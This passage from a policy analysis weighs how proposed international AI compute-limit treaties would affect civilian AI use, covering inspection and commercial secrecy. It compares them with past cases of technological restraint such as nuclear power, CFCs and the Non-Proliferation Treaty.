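Whether a halt leaves most civilian use in place depends heavily on how it treats existing models. An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it prohibits civilian and military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that limit, with no exception for older ones. If this treaty had come into force in mid-2025, the 50 to 100 models already above the limit would have become illegal to run.

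The chatbot firm in the example would have to switch off its product, and the start-up still couldn't begin. The X-ray firm could continue, but with more paperwork, because the treaty regulates everything between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer in that range must show that it follows suitable safeguards, which might include outside audits and risk assessments. Miotti would also have governments review the upper threshold at least once a year, with the expectation that they will lower it as algorithms improve. Each reduction could make more existing models illegal.

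Under the MIRI draft, C, the forgone civilian value, is mainly the improvement a state misses, but under the 2023 treaty it also includes much of what the state already has. C is therefore much larger under the 2023 treaty, even though both proposals cap training at 10^24 FLOP. In return, the 2023 treaty deals with models that are already dangerous, which the MIRI draft assumes do not yet exist. It also promises good-faith cooperation to share the benefits of safe AI around the world, but doesn't specify how.

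### Ending the halt

The civilian cost depends on how long the halt lasts, so states will want to know what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this for a compute limit similar to MIRI's, with the NATO countries and China as members. Governments would raise the limit one step each time an agreed condition was met. The earlier treaties Finke surveys, including the main nuclear agreements and the Montreal Protocol, mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. None of them defines success and ends once it is achieved.

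A good condition for raising the limit would track whether AI had become safer to develop. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, because they have money at stake. Suppose governments agreed to raise the limit once a capable model could resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a model, and none of them got past its safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A company that needed to pass only the first test could have declared the problem solved.

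Other conditions for ending a halt have different weaknesses. If the halt ended after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one. If it ended on a fixed date, companies that expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models, and interested parties would know exactly when to lobby. Civilian value therefore still puts pressure on a halt after states have joined, even if the agreement does not restrict existing products.

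Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If members still couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The halt in the MIRI draft has no end date. A state that withdraws must give a year's notice and either surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

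The five-year plan makes the civilian cost easier to predict, so governments might be more willing to sign it. It may also be too easy to end, because extending it requires agreement, and a government under pressure from its technology companies could withhold consent. Finke does not expect a compute limit alone to stop progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the limit. Customers would benefit from those improvements, but MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent them.

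### Most of the value may lie in future models

Critics can accept all of the draft's claims about existing products and still object that most of AI's expected value lies in models nobody has built yet. If they are right, leaving today's models in place preserves only a small part of that value.

Supporters can reply that existing models have not yet produced all the value they can. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the draft would let them continue. Specialist models could also improve within the limits. The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI's value would have grown without a halt and how long the halt lasts.

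Suppose AI produces 100 units of value in the first year. That value then grows by 20% a year during a halt, as use of existing models spreads, and by either 40% or 100% a year without one. At these invented rates, a halt forgoes the following shares of total value.

| Growth without a halt | Two-year halt | Five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 8% | 32% |
| 100% a year | 27% | 76% |

In the bottom right-hand case, every customer keeps every product, yet the economy misses three-quarters of the value it would have had. A halt can therefore leave most civilian use in place and still lose most civilian value. The reply is strong for a halt of a year or two, and for a longer one if progress would have been moderate anyway, but it is weak for the decades MIRI has in mind.

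Over such a period, Scher and colleagues have to rely on a different argument, that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify stopping. This argument concerns H, the harm avoided, and it could justify a halt even at an enormous civilian cost. But a government that doubts the 10% figure will not consider the halt inexpensive just because its citizens can keep using their current chatbots.

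The loss would be hardest to defend in medicine, since a delayed treatment can't help someone who has already died. The draft's exceptions for medical technology address this, but they also give companies a reason to describe a general model as a medical one, so inspectors would have to examine projects labeled medical more closely than others.

### Inspectors may learn commercial secrets

Even if a halt let a company keep all its customers, the company could lose the secrecy of its methods. Under the MIRI draft, any developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must show its code and data to a technical body, which passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the draft requires logs of who looked at what. But American and Chinese firms would still have to let inspectors from the other country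 review their training code.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains why careful inspectors may not be enough. He considers an agreement milder than a halt, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, a monitor might look at how the chips connect, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. This information could also reveal how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process, or which buildings do military work.

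His proposed remedy is filterability, the ability to separate proof of compliance from other information. An inspected company should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting their promise to ignore the rest. Some chips might eventually use cryptography to prove that a run stayed within the rules without revealing how it worked. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether the approach would withstand a hostile state is still conjecture.

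Better monitoring technology could also make the problem worse. A rival might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a long series of harmless-looking reports, especially by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements. A later AI system might learn more from the same records than anyone can today. Daley fears a cycle in which companies and governments release less data because they worry about spying, the missing data creates doubts about compliance, and those doubts lead to demands for more access. He notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

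A halt has an advantage over the agreement that Daley analyses, because at most sites inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was training a large model, and they might not need to see any code to do it. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow network cables could restrict a data centre to running models. Checking the cables would improve distinguishability while revealing very little about the company's methods.

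The advantage would shrink if developers found ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training across scattered sites. It also doesn't help firms in the middle band, where inspectors do read the code. These firms' most valuable methods might be safe in one sense, since they can use only techniques the technical body has already approved, but their data would still be exposed. Governments could spare more of these firms by raising the lower threshold, but would then know less about what those firms were training.

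If the technical body can't confirm that a group of chips is doing only permitted work, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. A company that runs existing models would therefore be worse off refusing inspection than accepting it. Continued civilian use under the agreement depends on monitoring that companies and rival governments can both accept, and the methods for it are still immature.

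## The view that valuable technologies have been given up before

Some researchers think people fairly often refuse technologies that would make them rich, contrary to the assumption behind Amodei's worry about the "glittering prize". They see economic value as one pressure among several, which a law, a professional taboo or public fear can outweigh.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has tried to quantify this. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger published case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials in 2023.

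### Three refusals and what they cost

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract climate change. The most discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried it. For decades scientists avoided writing about it, publishing one or two papers a year until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year, but neither of the two outdoor experiments proposed since 2010 went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, public funders followed their lead, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Large countries seem unwilling to act without evidence about the risks, which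 only experiments could supply.

By 2023 this restraint had lasted almost half a century, counting from the first proposals in 1974, but it may now be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, finds that advocates increasingly present geoengineering as an emergency remedy. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that private investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into ways of undoing the damage from carbon emissions, a category broader than cooling the planet with particles.

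The nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), covers particular countries. The US nuclear regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and new construction almost stopped. AI Impacts estimates the loss by imagining lighter rules under which a fifth of American electricity moves from coal to nuclear power and becomes $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper. That fifth is about 800 million megawatt-hours, so the saving is $16 billion a year. Reduced climate damage would be worth about $30 billion more, and cleaner air would prevent some 20,000 early deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to nothing and the health benefit a tenth as large.

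Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power more openly. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to revive the programme, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum held soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Fukushima also led Germany to phase out its reactors, and the last ones closed in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the German plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year, while saving $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk.

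Ordinary commercial failure explains some of the American case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that delays, cost overruns, and worries about safety and waste repeatedly crushed hopes for nuclear power. Commercial failure and regulation overlap as explanations, because the regulator caused some of the overruns. AI Impacts does not know whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

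In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and deliberately expose them to the disease, which can show within two months whether the vaccine works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered, but the first challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. It values those months at $0.8–1.8 trillion for the United States, by spreading the pandemic's estimated cost to the country of $10–22 trillion over 25 months. It estimates the worldwide loss from the delay at trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives.

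Ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, were responsible for much of the restraint on challenge trials. Congress created them in 1974 after a series of research scandals. They have since approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases, so the committees slow such trials without banning them.

The two-month figure seems too high. It depends on researchers finishing their preparations by July 2020, but according to the same case study, preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. A team that started in March would not have been ready until November, about when the ordinary trials finished. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that puts the possible gain at one to eight months. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, however, critics say that the Covid challenge trials produced few meaningful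 results, and one researcher points out that American companies could run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine.

### How restraint overcame the money

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes most of the restraint to social norms, especially norms against defying a regulator. A drug company that infected volunteers without a regulator's permission would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Accidents and scandals help sustain these norms. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, still cite Fukushima. Scientists have unusual influence early on, when a field is small enough for a few prominent people to decide what is respectable.

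The regulators also did not share in the profits. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get almost no credit if it goes well. An insulated regulator behaves as if w, the weight on civilian losses, were close to zero, so it can block technologies worth billions of dollars, including some it ought to allow.

Restraint can also reinforce itself. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. When American utilities stopped building reactors, they stopped learning how to build them more cheaply, and nuclear power stayed expensive. AI Impacts is unsure how far this would apply to AI, because developers might make dangerous systems without deploying many of them.

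There may be many more cases than people remember. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In England, would-be builders avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons better than cancelled projects, and later assume that a cancelled project could never have worked.

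His point about memory is good, but the list is weak evidence about technologies with civilian value. Most of the entries are military, and he acknowledges that cost, infighting or doubts about feasibility ended some of them. He also warns that AI lacks features that made restraint easier elsewhere, including a long development path with nothing profitable to sell.

### A prize that ruins the winner

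Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues instead that people may not need to resist temptation at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that nobody has to be talked out of building a machine that would harm its owner, just as no treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If powerful AI would probably kill the people who build it, accurate information might be enough to stop them.

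Grace uses simple games to show how the risk of destroying everyone changes a race. Two players each decide whether to build. A player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Without any further danger, this is an arms race, and both should build. Suppose there is also a probability p that building, by one player or both, destroys everyone, in which case nothing is taken and each player loses 10 units. If the rival abstains, a player can expect 9 − 20p from building and 0 from abstaining. If the rival builds, the player can expect −1 − 10p from building and −10 from abstaining. A player should therefore build whatever the rival does if p is below 0.45, do the same as the rival if p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and abstain whatever the rival does if p is above 0.9.

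| Chance of ruin | If the rival abstains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Abstain | Build |
| Above 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

In the middle range, two players who trust each other can both stop, and neither has a reason to cheat.

The games leave out civilian income. If a builder who survives also earns 10 units from customers, building against an abstaining rival is the better choice until p reaches 63%, instead of 45%. Civilian income therefore makes restraint harder, but the size of the catastrophe can matter much more. If each player loses 1,000 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, the threshold falls below 2%, even with the civilian income included. Grace says that her numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of building AI.

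Grace's argument depends on how strongly builders believe in the danger. She reports that the median AI researcher in a survey gave a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity. At those odds, whether building AI is in a builder's interest depends on how large a loss the builder has in mind. People who work on AI may also have different incentives from everyone else. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. The fact that developers are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside.

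### The Montreal Protocol

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. They are the clearest example of governments agreeing to phase out a profitable civilian product. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

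OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs in 1987, that goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and that existing equipment relying on them was worth more than $128 billion. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. Its members later changed this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995, with a few exemptions for essential uses.

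Customers kept their refrigerators because chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, so giving up CFCs meant losing only a small part of the value they had made possible. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that the companies expected to charge five to ten times as much for the substitutes as for CFCs. Replacing $500 million of CFCs like for like would have added $2–4.5 billion a year to the cost of the $28 billion of goods and services that relied on them. The real increase was probably smaller, since many users needed less of the substitute or none. Electronics firms, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

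DuPont, the American company that made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent a decade resisting controls. In the 1970s it warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans. The United States still banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978. European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe say that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. The drop in demand left them with too many factories and thin profits.

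DuPont changed its position on CFCs in 1986. Its scientists had calculated that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules unless there was an international agreement. They also saw a business opportunity in substitutes, which were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete and margins would be higher. But customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained on sale. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before governments signed the treaty.

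*Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, says that DuPont still campaigned against effective controls after 1987. In March 1988, within a week of a scientific report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. They doubt that climate policy will find such favourable conditions, because its costs fall on a concentrated group of industries.

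The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from nonmembers, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Another ban covered products from nonmembers that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments considered extending it to goods made with CFCs but not containing any, but dropped the idea because inspectors often could not detect the difference. Negotiators wanted these measures to draw countries in and to stop factories from moving abroad. The OECD says it is hard to separate their effect from that of the other policies, and smuggling became a serious problem.

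Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person had ten extra years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund paid their additional cost of switching. Richer members agreed to provide $240 million for 1991–93, including $80 million to cover India and China when they joined, and over $1 billion more by 1999. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty. The payments have continued. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* set a budget of $965 million for 2024–26, and the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a total of $4.5 billion allocated to developing countries by June 2026.

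### Who could have kept the money

AI Impacts's biggest reason for doubt is that, although society may have lost trillions of dollars in these cases, it is unclear how much of that the people who held back could have kept. A large country that cooled the planet would gain about $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the estimated global benefit. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility can't charge for. According to the challenge-trial study, Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions in extra profit from a vaccine two months earlier. This is doubtful according to the later synthesis, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

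| Case | Was abstention global? | Was there a substitute? | Did rivals gain? | Could those who abstained have kept the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Yes, up to 2023 | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | No, since nobody went ahead | Only a small part |
| Nuclear power | No: France gets about 70% of its electricity from it | Coal, gas and later renewables | Little, since power plants mostly serve nearby customers | Partly |
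| Covid challenge trials | No: Britain funded some | Ordinary large trials | No clear case | Disputed |
| CFCs | Nearly, but in stages | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, until the treaty covered them too | Yes, and producers could also sell the substitutes |

PharmaVoice describes Britain as more open to challenge trials than other countries, which is another reason not to treat that case as worldwide restraint.

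AI Impacts' greatest doubt about the comparison with AI concerns how easily developers can capture a technology's value. An AI developer can charge for each use of its model, and the group expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Its three cases therefore show that societies will give up large benefits, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will give up large revenues. The CFC case is better evidence about companies, but the biggest producer agreed only once it expected to earn more from the replacement, and an AI halt would offer developers no replacement to sell.

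Restraint by only some countries may also be less useful for AI. The risk from nuclear waste grows with the number of plants, so someone who worries about it can count every cancelled reactor as a gain. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts points out. If so, an AI halt that held in Germany and Italy but not in France would fail, even though the same pattern counts as a successful refusal of nuclear power.

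## What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian industry

In the 1960s, West Germany and Italy bargained hard for nuclear power, though both countries have since closed their reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have had little political value without West Germany, Italy and Japan as members. All three had already had to accept that they would not own nuclear weapons, but they were much less willing to sign anything that might exclude them from the nuclear industry.

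### What people expected of nuclear power

The nuclear power industry was still small when treaty negotiations began in 1965. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* counts 66 power reactors in nine countries that year, with a total capacity of 7.1 gigawatts (GW), about as much as seven large reactors today.

In the 1960s, the nuclear industry was convinced that it had found the answer to cheap and reliable energy, according to Juhn and Kupitz in *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl*. Resources' *Nuclear Reactions* reports that American utilities announced plans for more than 17 GW of new reactors in the first nine months of 1966, over three times the total for all of 1965. Those plans came to more than twice the world's operating nuclear capacity a year earlier.

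Goodman and Krymm collected forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980.

| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1974 | 102 |

The 1967 forecast was far too high. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, puts world nuclear capacity at about 110 GW at the end of 1978, less than forecasters had expected the United States alone to have two years later.

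Longer-range forecasts were even less accurate. In September 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought the world would most likely have 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Bodanski (2004) gives the actual figure around 2002 as 360 GW, a tenth of the forecast, and the IAEA (2008) put it at only 372 GW six years later.

These forecasts suggest that governments would have been very reluctant to accept any treaty that restricted nuclear power itself, though we can't tell from them exactly what officials in Bonn, Rome and Tokyo had in mind.

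### Three countries with something to lose

The superpowers spent much of the first two years of negotiations arguing about whether a proposed NATO nuclear force would give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. They settled this at the end of 1966, when the United States dropped the plan. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed harder on what they would get in return for not acquiring them.

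Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board of governors, writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the most industrialised countries without nuclear weapons feared a commercial handicap. The nuclear powers would remain free to do as they liked, and their civilian companies might benefit from military research. There were precedents. Shaker, who served on Egypt's delegation, notes that methods of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that fissions easily) came directly from the atomic bomb project. Methods of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel also came from military work.

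In April 1967 Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, told parliament that West Germany would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy. He said the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on this principle.

The worry about industrial by-products of weapons work was probably exaggerated. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called the benefit to industry "infinitesimal". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Sweden, which had an advanced nuclear programme and no bomb, also said that civilian reactor research could manage without knowledge from weapons work. Switzerland wanted a binding duty to share any by-products, but the treaty mentions them only in its preamble.

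Italy was more worried about fuel. It had little coal or oil and had nearly exhausted its sites for hydroelectric dams. Reactors would reduce its oil imports, but most needed enriched uranium, which came mainly from the United States. Shaker estimates that the three American enrichment plants could do 17.1 million units of enrichment work a year, compared with 400,000 at the British plant and at most 300,000 at the French one. A country could therefore have a good commercial reason to want its own enrichment plant even if it had no interest in a bomb.

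In May 1968, Australian diplomats met German colleagues at the United Nations and reported in a secret cable to Canberra (Department of External Affairs, 1968) that Japan, Italy and West Germany had all told Washington the treaty must not inhibit enrichment. West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and both intended to argue that the treaty did not stop them from sharing the technology with others. Japan had rejected American pressure to classify its own centrifuge research, saying that its constitution gave the government no power to do so.

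In the same cable, German officials disagree about industrial espionage. The ambassador, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, said it was no longer an issue. But Rolf Ramisch, from the foreign office's disarmament section, said German companies still worried about inspectors in plants that made or processed fuel, because small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a great deal over time. He added that some American companies shared the concern.

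### What Articles III and IV say

Articles I and II ban new nuclear powers and forbid the existing ones to hand over weapons or help other states make them. Article III covers inspection, and Article IV covers civilian industry.

Article III(1) requires every non-nuclear-weapon member to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the state does not divert the material to explosives. Article III(2) forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. This rule also covers buyers outside the treaty, so a country could not avoid inspection of what it bought from members by refusing to join.

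The third paragraph protects industry by requiring that safeguards comply with Article IV and avoid hampering a member's economic or technological development, or international trade in nuclear goods. The fourth lets states negotiate safeguards agreements alone or in groups. Talks must begin within 180 days, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of their start.

Article IV begins by declaring that all members have an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members must enjoy this right "without discrimination" and exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told Parliament in June 1967 that everyone accepted the need for "full and free development of civil nuclear technology" (Hansard, 1967).

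The second paragraph of Article IV concerns help from other countries, and negotiators changed it several times. The August 1967 draft mentioned only a right to take part in exchanging information. Italy wanted a right to buy nuclear materials and equipment, and the final text added materials and equipment to the exchange. Nigeria objected that a right to participate meant little unless someone had a duty to cooperate, so members also "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. Members in a position to help must also contribute to peaceful nuclear energy elsewhere, with particular attention to developing countries.

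The duty to cooperate was weaker than it looked. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that members would have to cooperate only as far as they were able, and that reciprocity might affect what they did. Italy had asked the nuclear powers to transfer fixed amounts of fissile material to other states. According to Shaker, diplomats praised the idea but never examined it seriously. Article IV therefore promised firmly that the treaty would not forbid civilian work, but was much vaguer in promising that anyone would supply the means to do it.

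### The American and British offers

The inspection clause was one of the hardest for non-nuclear countries to accept, because the nuclear powers were exempt. American officials had seen this problem early. Fisher (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalls an earlier American proposal that the major nuclear powers open a growing number of their own peaceful activities to inspection.

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself, N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* reported. He offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear activities, except those connected with national security, once the treaty's safeguards applied elsewhere. Two days later Mulley made a similar offer for Britain, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only", according to Hansard (1967).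 The Soviet Union refused to make such an offer.

The offers were meant to expose American and British companies to the same risk that German companies faced, that an inspector would learn their secrets. This would not protect a German company's secrets, but it would help if the company cared mainly about falling behind its competitors. Goldschmidt doubts that the offers changed much. The two governments could decide which plants to exclude, which he compares to letting a traveller choose which suitcases the customs officer will open. The IAEA also had little reason to spend money checking civilian plants in countries that already had nuclear weapons.

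### Who would inspect Western Europe

Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, already had inspectors in West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and these countries wanted the treaty to accept its inspections as sufficient. According to the Wilson Center, British reports from European capitals in 1967 described deep concern that the IAEA might absorb Euratom's role and expose companies to commercial espionage.

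Moscow would not agree, because one of its main aims was to have outsiders check that West Germany was not building a bomb, and it thought Euratom would let the Germans inspect themselves. Because of the dispute, the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 left Article III blank. In January 1968 the superpowers produced a full text, and Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, welcomed its "agreed safeguards article".

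Under the compromise, the IAEA treats Euratom much like a national accounting system. Euratom keeps its inspectors and records, and the IAEA checks Euratom's findings. This is why Article III allows states to conclude agreements in groups. Western European governments kept a familiar organisation between their companies and the IAEA, but they still had to accept IAEA oversight.

### How the inspection rules protect companies

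Article III left the details of safeguards for later. More than 50 countries worked them out in 1970 and 1971 in a model agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Before the treaty, safeguards had usually applied to particular plants or shipments. The new model covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material but limited what inspectors could do to verify it.

Much of the model agreement seems designed to address the complaints of the 1960s. Inspectors must not unduly interfere with the running of a plant. The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and it must examine especially sensitive designs on site if the state asks. It must protect commercial secrets and may not pass what it learns to other governments. A state can also object to a particular inspector, although repeated refusals may be referred to the IAEA's board.

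The model also limits where inspectors go. During routine inspections they may visit only agreed "strategic points" and consult the required records. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the state may ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around it. Inspectors can then measure the material going in and coming out without watching the step. Mining and ore processing are exempt from safeguards.

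There is even a ceiling on inspectors' time. For a reactor it is one-sixth of an inspector's working year. For a large plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is

30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput of material, whichever is greater, in units called effective kilograms. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. A plant handling 400 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore face up to 600 inspector-days. If it grew to 1,600 kilograms, the maximum would double to 1,200, although the plant would have four times as much plutonium. The model sets a lower bound for this ceiling, so that even a small plant of this type could face up to one and a half inspector-years.

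These rules reduced R, the harm done by what inspection reveals. In principle, they worked reasonably well because inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, often without learning how a company designed its equipment. But the rules also made the IAEA less likely to discover anything undeclared, since routine inspections kept to places agreed in advance.

### Everything short of an explosion

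Goldschmidt summarises the treaty as "a nuclear explosion is prohibited, but everything not prohibited is allowed". He counts every stage of producing and processing nuclear fuel as allowed, even stages that yield material for bombs. The ban also covered peaceful explosions, so the treaty did forbid one civilian use, for which Article V offered compensation.

The German diplomats in the Australian cable read the treaty much the same way. Schnippenkoetter said a non-nuclear state could do any nuclear work short of assembling a weapon. The later safeguards model doesn't restrict states to peaceful uses either. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military purpose, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

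The first important result was Urenco, an enrichment partnership between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The three governments signed the agreement in March 1970, as the treaty entered into force. An older European agreement had barred West Germany from making plutonium or enriching uranium above 2.1%. Goldschmidt says the German government believed Article IV cancelled those limits, and none of its Western European partners objected.

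The Germans and Dutch were already working together on centrifuges, so the treaty did not create Urenco. But it gave them a strong argument that a non-nuclear country could own part of a commercial enrichment business without breaking its promise under the treaty. The business also made commercial sense because Europe depended heavily on American fuel. However, the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it further for a bomb, so a country that masters the civilian technology has done much of the work needed for a weapon.

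### What the bargain achieved

Forty non-nuclear states had ratified the treaty when it entered into force, and 111 countries had signed it by the end of 1979. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify until 1975 and 1976. Goldschmidt describes long parliamentary debates about civilian freedom and commercial competition. The treaty protected civilian industry, but a competitor's freedom to sell without following its export rules still mattered. One of the last obstacles disappeared in 1975, when France, which had stayed outside the treaty, promised to follow its rules on nuclear exports.

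This is good evidence that civilian value can delay an arms agreement. M, the military value the three countries would forgo, was fairly small because they had already accepted life without nuclear weapons. They still waited nearly seven years or more after the treaty opened for signature, partly because of how it might affect their companies.

Commercial fears do not explain everything, though. An electricity company needs fuel, but it doesn't need the right to do all work short of assembling a bomb. Some German officials may have wanted to keep a military option open, and a commercial argument was a respectable way to defend it. Many governments also resented a treaty that let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. India and Brazil objected to this unequal treatment and wanted to be allowed to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, so Article IV did not satisfy them.

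The promise to industry also made the treaty less effective. A country could lawfully build an enrichment plant, accumulate plutonium under safeguards, and leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Inspectors might detect a diversion, but they could not object to a stockpile that the treaty allowed. Ramisch warned in 1968 that even the IAEA's margin of error might be dangerous. He calculated that 1–2% of the plutonium the world expected to produce in 1980 would be enough for several hundred bombs. The Australian diplomats added a comment for Canberra that he seemed to ignore that most of the plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons.

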